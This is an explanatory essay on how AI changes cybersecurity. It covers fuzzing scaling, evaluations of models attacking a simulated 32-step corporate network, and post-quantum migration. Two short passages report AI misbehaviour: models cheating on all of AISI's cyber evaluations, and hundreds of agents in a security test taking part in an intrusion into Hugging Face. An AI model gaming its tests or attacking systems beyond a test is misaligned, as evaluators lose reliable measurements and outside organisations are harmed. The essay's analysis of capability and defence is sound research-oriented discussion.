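Fuzzers, which test programs on random inputs, show how much feedback helps in real software. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. A random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. But many fuzzers record which branches each input reaches, and build further inputs from any that reach a new branch. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, such a fuzzer can find them in about a thousand tries, provided each try changes the right byte. Böhme and Cadar say this feedback lets a fuzzer reach gradually deeper into the code.

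New bugs still take more and more computing to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers of this kind on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. But when the time was fixed, each doubling of the machines added only a roughly constant number of discoveries, so finding more bugs required exponentially more machines.

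A program with ten bugs shows how both can be true. Suppose the most common bug shows up about once in 1,000 random inputs, and each of the others is half as common as the one before. The tenth then shows up about once in 512,000 inputs. Twice as many machines get through those inputs in half the time, so they find all ten bugs twice as fast. But in a fixed time, doubling the machines finds only one more bug. This is much like key search, where doubling the machines lets an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time. *Fuzzing* (Reid, 2020), a summary of the study, quotes a comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

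Böhme and Falk apply the rule to Google, which was fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose those machines had stopped finding anything, and Google then used 100 times as many for a month and found and fixed five critical bugs. An attacker using the same fuzzer for a month would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more critical bugs.

They simulated the larger fleets by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by two, four, eight and so on, as if more machines had produced the same inputs sooner. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating, so finding each new bug should take more computing power than they estimated. Their rule describes tools that generate inputs largely at random, without understanding the program.

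### Do models that read code escape this curve?

A language model can read the program instead. Suppose the program fails only when a certain number in a file equals 3,141,592,653. A fuzzer that gets no partial feedback on the number needs billions of tries, but anyone who reads the code can see the number. Reading can also reveal mistakes that never cause a crash, such as some that Claude Mythos Preview found in cryptographic libraries.

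There is good evidence that newer models miss fewer flaws. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a test by XBOW, a security company that had ten experts examine Mythos Preview. The model missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could also see the source code. This supports the idea that reading the code helps, but it doesn't show how the effort needed to find each further flaw grows.

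The closest evidence on how much compute hacking takes comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that gives models hacking challenges with a hidden piece of text to retrieve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 of these challenges. The models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens raises the success rate by a roughly similar amount, much as multiplying the effort does in the fuzzing curve.

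However, switching to a better model helps more than giving the old one a larger budget. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the 71 challenges, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. Adding machines to a fuzzer, by contrast, increases its budget without making its search more efficient.

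So models that read code probably still need increasing amounts of computation to find each new bug, but developers keep lowering the starting amount. The evidence is indirect because the challenges have planted answers, which makes them more like known bugs than unknown ones. A direct test would give one model the same large program at computing budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units and count the distinct, confirmed bugs at each. If every doubling added about the same number, the fuzzing rule would apply to that model too. Repeating the test with a newer model would show whether the computation needed falls by a fixed factor or the curve changes shape.

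### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Finding one flaw is only part of an intrusion. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 computers in four separate parts of the network, with vulnerabilities that form a 32-step chain from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. The agent can already reach the network, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that it starts without any login details.

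The models in the table each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Runs that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the last two completion rates. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, the differences between the top three are weak evidence, since two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6. The gap between zero and six is more convincing. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. No model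 had completed that simulation before.

In July AISI added two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI cautions that a model may stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for that step or because it has lost track of a long plan.

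These results count against the idea that an intruder must search whole chains. Even with only two options at each of 32 steps, there would be 2^32, or 4.3 billion, possible chains. That is more than 40 for every token in the budget, so a model could not list them all. McFadyen and colleagues say that the evaluators told the models only whether they had completed the task, not whether they had made partial progress. That feedback came from the network itself, where a password either opens an account or doesn't.

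A long chain of steps is still hard for an unreliable agent. If it got each step right 90 percent of the time and could never retry, it would complete all 32 steps in 3 percent of runs. At 98 percent per step, it would complete them in 52 percent. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in success at the whole attack. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, designed its *CyScenarioBench* test around this problem. Irregular says models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

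AISI says it cannot tell from the simulation whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the network has no active defenders, few of the security tools a real one would have, and no penalty for setting off an alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. The designers also made sure that a complete route existed, which an intruder can't count on in a real network. And 20 hours is short for a serious operation, which can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

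Cheating can also make a success rate overstate how well a model carries out the attack the designers intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### What a larger budget buys

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do the task. The earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, as were three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the simulation. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, but one short of the full 32 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off much lower, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

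AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the three finished the attack, but at these prices, cost alone would not stop a small group from making many long attempts with such models.

If intrusion were an all-or-nothing search, longer tasks should quickly become infeasible. In the worked example without feedback, going from eight stages to 16 raises the number of chains from 10^16 to 10^32. AISI found much slower growth when it compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The number of tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would therefore need about five to ten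 times as many tokens.

AISI's own rounded examples suggest faster growth. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, about a thousandfold increase for 60 times the human time. That is still polynomial growth, far slower than the combinatorial growth in the example.

However, the comparison includes only tasks that at least one agent solved. No agent would have solved a task that required an all-or-nothing search, so such tasks are missing from the data. The measurement shows that many hacking tasks avoid combinatorial explosion, but not that all of them do. A person who can finish a task in a day has presumably also found a way to avoid searching every combination, so measuring difficulty by human completion time excludes the same tasks.

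### How much repeated attempts help

An attacker can also run the same agent repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 30 percent, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Evaluators call this repeated sampling and often report pass@k, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k separate tries.

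The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and attempts by the same model on the same target seldom are. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on half of all networks and never on the other half, because those lack the only kind of weakness it can exploit. Its average success rate is again 30 percent. But on a randomly chosen network, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about 50 percent, and a thousand attempts do no better. More attempts help when failures are due to chance, but not when the model lacks a necessary skill or the network lacks a flaw the model can exploit.

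Splitting a fixed budget also makes each attempt shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long on five tests outside cybersecurity. Splitting raised the share of tasks solved by 28 percentage points on medical questions and 19 points on general-knowledge questions, but by only 3 to 6 points on three sets of programming and mathematics tasks that take many steps at a computer. Newer models tended to gain less, and three of the latest did worse on the mathematics tasks with ten attempts than with one.

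This comparison was not run on the hacking tasks, but the 30-million-token minimum for The Last Ones suggests that parallel attempts become useful once each one is long enough to have a real chance of success. An attacker who divided 100 million tokens into ten equal runs would have only 10 million for each, and no model has completed the attack with so few. Three runs of 33 million would work better.

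### Many agents on one target

Agents that share what they find can avoid repeating one another's work. In the eight-stage example, 10,000 agents that never communicate must each solve every stage. If they share their results, one agent's success at a stage lets all the others start from there, so they finish in eight rounds. RAND saw a simple version of this when one AI model used the progress a different model had already made in the same system, saving time and money. In July 2026, according to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

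This is strategy search, and it differs from guessing keys because the agents can try different kinds of approach and drop the ones that look unpromising. Sharing results also makes their attempts less alike, since an agent that knows what has failed can try something else. That only helps if the agents think of different approaches, and a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same ones.

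Using more agents saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tries, and each try could alert active defenders. Suppose each try in the eight-stage example has a 1 percent chance of alerting somebody. A single agent that works through the options one by one needs about 400 tries on average, and has a 2 percent chance of getting through unnoticed. A group that tries all 100 options at once at every stage finishes much sooner, but it makes 800 tries, which lowers its chance of going unnoticed to about 1 in 3,000. An agent with good enough judgement to succeed on its third try at each stage would need only 24 tries, and would get through unnoticed 79 percent of the time.

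## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can run the same AI agents on their own programs and networks before an intruder does. They also choose the algorithms and key lengths, which an attacker can't do. In the long run these advantages probably outweigh what AI gives to attackers. But they help only if defenders act on what they learn, which can take from a few days to 20 years.

### The price of a longer key

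The claim that complexity theory favours defenders is strongest for symmetric ciphers. AES-256 runs 14 rounds where AES-128 runs 10, so encrypting a block takes about 40 percent more work. But the number of keys rises from 2^128 to 2^256, so brute force takes about 3 × 10^38 times as long.

Public-key schemes offer defenders a worse bargain.

| Change | Cost to the defender | Extra work for an attacker with ordinary computers |
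|---|---|---|
| AES, 128-bit key to 256-bit | 1.4 times the computation | 2^128 times |
| RSA, 2,048-bit key to 3,072-bit | about 3.4 times the computation | 2^16 (65,536) times |
| RSA, 3,072-bit key to 15,360-bit | about 125 times the computation | 2^128 times |
| Classic McEliece, smallest version to largest | public key about 5 times as long | about 1,700 times |

The RSA figures assume that the work of using a private key grows with the cube of the key's length, as it does with the simplest arithmetic methods. The attacker's figure for McEliece comes from Saarinen's conditional estimate of the work needed to recover a key.

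Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA suggested moving to 3,072-bit RSA in December as a stopgap for systems whose owners cannot yet upgrade them. The longer key still adds much more work for an attacker using ordinary computers than for the defender. But it makes an attack by a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm only about 3.4 times harder, and the defender's work grows by at least as much.

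Users may also reject longer keys. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme instead of doubling its key size, because its advantages were small size and speed.

### Finding every bug, or proving there are none

Software has no equivalent of a longer key, so defenders have to remove its flaws. Saarinen is optimistic that they can benefit from doing so, because AI can't find bugs that aren't there. Once a defender fixes a flaw and everyone installs the fix, no later attacker can exploit that flaw, however capable.

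However, a defender has to find all the flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defender's AI system finds 95 of them. If the attacker's system also has a 95 percent chance of finding any given flaw, and its misses are independent of the defender's, it will almost certainly find at least one of the remaining five. If the attacker uses the same model and it misses the same five, the attacker finds nothing. In practice, the two systems' misses partly overlap, so defenders gain a lot from checking their code with several different models, and from checking again whenever a better one comes out.

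AI also makes careful programming faster. In three recent projects, Saarinen had models write each cryptographic scheme twice, once as a slow, readable program that follows the scheme's paper and once as a fast program for real use. He then checked that both gave the same results. Each project took one or two weeks, and he estimates it would have taken five times as long without AI. He expects that even casual programmers will soon be able to prove that two such versions always give the same results, which used to be too much work.

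A proof of this kind can cover a space too large to search. A few lines of algebra prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers, without trying every pair. In the same way, a proof that two programs always agree covers all 2^128 values of a 128-bit input without running either program. Path explosion makes it impractical for a proof to handle each path separately, but a good proof handles many paths with one argument.

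Even a correct proof covers only the property someone thought to specify. If the designers of TENEX had proved that it accepted only the right password, users could still have discovered that password one character at a time. Saarinen adds that some proofs needed to defend against AI cryptanalysis may be so complex that they are basically beyond human comprehension.

In one online discussion of AI, a participant predicted that defenders would win decisively, partly for reasons of complexity theory. If humanity survives, the participant wrote, people will remember today's easy hacking much as they remember pirates, a great threat that now hardly matters. The prediction is plausible for symmetric encryption and verified software, but the piracy analogy supports it less well than the mathematics does. Merchant ships never became impossible to board. Piracy declined largely because navies hunted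 pirates and governments closed the ports that sheltered them, and it returned off Somalia in the 2000s when nobody did either. Hackers can work from any country that won't arrest them.

### How fast do people fix what AI finds?

Finding flaws has become cheap. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that a series of British government hackathons used £13,000 worth of tokens, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time, which was the main constraint because the AI agents produced possible flaws faster than people could confirm them.

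Defenders can quickly lose what they gain from AI scanning if they have too few people to check the results. Suppose an agent reports 400 possible flaws a week and a team can check 100. After ten weeks, 3,000 reports are waiting, and some probably describe serious flaws that an attacker with a similar agent could also find. Faster scanning would make the queue longer, so the team would do better to automate the checking or scan only the most important systems.

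There is little public data on how long repairs take. Saarinen said in August that software patching was at an all-time high, but a count of patches doesn't show how long each flaw stayed open. The most useful figure would be the median number of days from discovery until most users have installed the patch. Some repairs have gone well. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, an AI scan in October found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released patches before announcing it. But attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old program with the patched one, so users who are slow to install a patch are in more danger after its release than before.

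The surge in discoveries doesn't seem to have caused a similar surge in attacks so far. In July, CyberScoop mentioned a report that found no material change in the threat level across the internet. This is early evidence at best, because intelligence agencies had warned only a month earlier that AI models able to cause havoc were months away. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers have since used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

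AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Ding and Anderson write that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their recent models, and that Z.AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. The head start may be short, because in AISI's simulated network an open-weight model did about as well as a closed one released less than seven months earlier. The British organisers also found that, with a well-designed process around them, many models just below the frontier scan code about as well as the best. Half a year is plenty of time for a company whose software updates automatically, but very little for the owner of a factory controller that hasn't been updated since it was installed.

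### AI and China's candidate standards

A software patch can't fix a mathematical weakness in the algorithm's specification, as PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, notes of the July attacks. Somebody has to choose another algorithm and replace the first one everywhere. This takes far less work if the weakness is found before anyone depends on the scheme.

China's new competition for encryption standards shows how AI can help at that stage. In September 2026 its organisers published 119 proposals for researchers around the world to test. *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement*, a translated Reuters story published by Boursorama, describes a report of 30 November by researchers at Tampere University in Finland, where Saarinen works, and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China. The researchers recorded 556 security flaws in the first two months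 and credited Chinese AI models with 63, including 25 they rated critical. One model from Z.AI accounted for 56 of the 63. The Shanghai AI Laboratory separately reported flaws in three proposals.

The 556 findings average almost five per proposal, so they don't represent 556 broken schemes. They also don't show that AI found a mathematical weakness in most of the schemes, because the researchers looked for errors in the submitted software as well as in the mathematics, and Reuters doesn't report how many findings were of each kind. Most could easily be code flaws, as they were among the full-strength schemes that AI models broke in CryptanalysisBench. A designer can correct faulty code and keep the scheme, whereas a serious design flaw may be a reason to drop it.

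Finding either kind of flaw at this point helps defenders, because nobody has encrypted anything important with these proposals. Two months is also very little time for testing. A scheme that survives it has passed a useful test, but it has been tested much less than AES.

### Why replacing an algorithm takes so long

Attackers benefit from every delay in replacing a scheme that is already in use. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If a replacement takes 15 years and somebody breaks another public-key scheme every five years, many systems will always be running a broken one. According to AI Frontiers, this would be nearly as bad as having no public-key encryption.

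Some replacements are much quicker. NIST approved ML-KEM in August 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet*, and little more than two years later most of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare was using it. A few companies control most browsers and a large share of web servers, and they can update both automatically. Elsewhere, applications and devices often ship with their own cryptography. MeriTalk reports that the security company QuSecure gives this as a reason changes can take years, because an organisation has to update each one separately. Some old hardware cannot run the new algorithms. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be repaired immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

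US federal agencies must change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030, those systems' digital signatures by the end of 2031, and most of the rest by 2035. CyberScoop reports that officials and companies have considered moving faster, partly because attackers can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until somebody finds a way to read it, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

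Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records in 2034, using an old public-key scheme to agree on an AES key, and the records need to stay private for 30 years. The scheme has to resist every attack discovered before 2064, even if the hospital replaces it in 2035. A long AES key doesn't help if an attacker recorded the exchange that produced it and can break that exchange.

Signatures are different because an attacker who learns to forge them in 2045 can't go back and log in to a bank in 2034. So it makes sense to replace key agreement first. Signatures on long-lived things, such as property records or the software in a satellite, still need to resist later attacks.

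### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

After Anthropic's lattice results, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged people to use the highest possible cryptographic standards. According to NPR, it also recommended hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems designed to let people replace any one scheme quickly.

Chrome already uses a hybrid. It sets up connections with both ML-KEM and an older method, X25519, and calculates the session key from the two results. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing over the next ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent.

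How well a hybrid protects a connection depends on the attacker. If somebody finds a way to break ML-KEM with ordinary computers, X25519 will still protect the connection. But a large quantum computer could break X25519 with Shor's algorithm, leaving only ML-KEM. To guard against a quantum attack on lattices, a hybrid would need a second post-quantum scheme from another family, and there are few to choose from. The smallest version of Classic McEliece has a public key of about 261,000 bytes, more than 300 times as long as the smallest ML-KEM key, and there was bad news about Classic McEliece too in August. Steven Murdoch of University College London said there would be "no obvious replacement" if lattice schemes proved insecure, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

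The ability to replace algorithms, which engineers call crypto-agility, shortens the delay that helps attackers. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler told MeriTalk that an organisation's readiness depends on how quickly it can respond when the recommended algorithms change. An organisation could test this by timing a practice switch. Supporting several algorithms also carries a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick two computers into choosing the weakest one they share. Removing old algorithms promptly is therefore as important as adding new ones.

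### The warnings of 2 December

AI Frontiers warned in September that intelligence agencies tend to keep it secret when they break an algorithm, and that an AI laboratory which broke public-key encryption might have to do the same. In a partly similar case, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office announced on 2 December that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that they did not identify the affected systems and that they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI abilities.

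The agencies may not have been talking about the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA referred to several companies and left its lattice standards unchanged. The agency also told operators of classified networks to find and remove other methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and it had never approved them for those networks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. This is only partly reassuring, because Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and NIST's statement the next day named no algorithms either.

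Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice the same day. Their two-sentence statement, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, urges organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and mentions no discovery. Two days earlier, Anthropic had said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which the main standards depend. The advice to move is still right, because Shor's algorithm would break RSA on a vastly smaller quantum computer than the new lattice attack needs.

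A short period of secrecy helps defenders if they can use it to make repairs. But the people who need to repair most of the world's systems were not told, and an owner who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide what to replace first. Secrets can also leak, and CBS News notes that an attack stored at an AI company is a target for theft. Peikert, who belongs to the review group, argued in November that AI companies should give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). He worried that uncertainty about what AI can break might push people to abandon sound schemes. Migrations are so slow that an unnecessary one would waste a lot of time and money.

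### Sharing keys without public-key encryption

In the world Impagliazzo called Minicrypt, software companies could still sign updates, which would help them distribute fixes, but strangers could not agree on a secret key over an open line. AI Frontiers proposes preparing for this now by building a network of trusted intermediaries.

Each user would first get a secret key that they share with the intermediary, probably in physical form, much as a SIM card holds a secret shared with a phone company. When the user wants to visit a website, the intermediary creates a new session key and sends it to both sides, encrypting each copy with the key it shares with the recipient. Many company networks already work this way, using a system called Kerberos that dates from the 1980s. An intermediary also reduces the number of keys that a million people would need to communicate with each other from about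 500 billion, one for each pair, to a million.

The drawback is that the intermediary knows every session key. It could read everybody's messages or forge new ones, and a government could order it to. AI Frontiers compares this to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the US government proposed in the 1990s and would have held the keys to. Few people adopted the chip, partly because public-key software gave them an alternative. Without public-key encryption, people would no longer have that alternative. The intermediary would also be a convenient place to check people's identity or age, or to cut them off from the internet. Today a spy agency that wants somebody's messages usually has to get into a particular phone or computer. With an intermediary's cooperation, it could collect messages from millions of people at once.

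AI Frontiers suggests dividing the job among several providers in different countries, for example five, so that any three have to cooperate to produce a session key. Adi Shamir published a way to split secrets like this in 1979. If the secret is 7, the user's software picks a random curve whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each provider a different point on it. The points at x = 1, 2 and 3 have heights of 10, 15 and 22. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so a website that receives three can work out the 7. With only two points, every possible secret still fits some curve, and in the wrap-around arithmetic that real systems use, each secret is equally likely, so no amount of intelligence or computing power would help two dishonest providers find it. The same is true of the one-time pad.

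Three dishonest providers could still read everything, and allied governments share intelligence. AI Frontiers accepts that the arrangement would be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which requires no trust in any provider, but argues that a system built without time pressure would protect privacy better than one built in an emergency. That is a good reason to agree on the design and test it. Deploying it before it is needed would be riskier, because a government that wanted access to messages could then require people to use it even while public-key encryption still worked.
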